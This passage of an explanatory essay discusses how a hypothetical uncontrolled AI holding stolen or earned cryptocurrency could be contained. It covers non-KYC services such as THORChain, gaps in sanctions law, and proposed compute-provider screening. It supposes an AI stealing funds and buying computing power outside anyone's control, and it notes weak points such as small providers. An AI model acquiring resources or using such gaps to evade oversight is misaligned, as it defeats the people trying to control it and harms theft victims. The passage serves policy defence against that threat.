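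A few services would probably serve the AI anyway. THORChain, for example, does not check its customers' identities, as AsiaOne reports.

The law may also be less ready for an AI than for North Korea. The US law behind the Tornado Cash sanctions covers property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and an AI is neither. Issuers could still freeze coins the AI had stolen, because those belong to the victim, but money it had earned would be harder to seize. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) warns that if nobody controls the AI or the programs that hold its funds, there may be no clear way to confiscate the money or prosecute anyone. Qu and colleagues suggest laws that would let courts freeze or seize an AI's funds and keep the people who deployed or profited from it liable.

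Companies that rent out computing power could do more than banks to limit how much an AI benefits from its money. North Korea can buy fuel from many traders who ask few questions, but far fewer companies have thousands of AI chips to rent. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power. If the large providers also checked who was behind every big order, an AI with billions of dollars in stolen ether would struggle to spend it on computing power, which it would need most. These checks would be much less effective against an AI that needed only a few hundred machines and could rent them from small companies.
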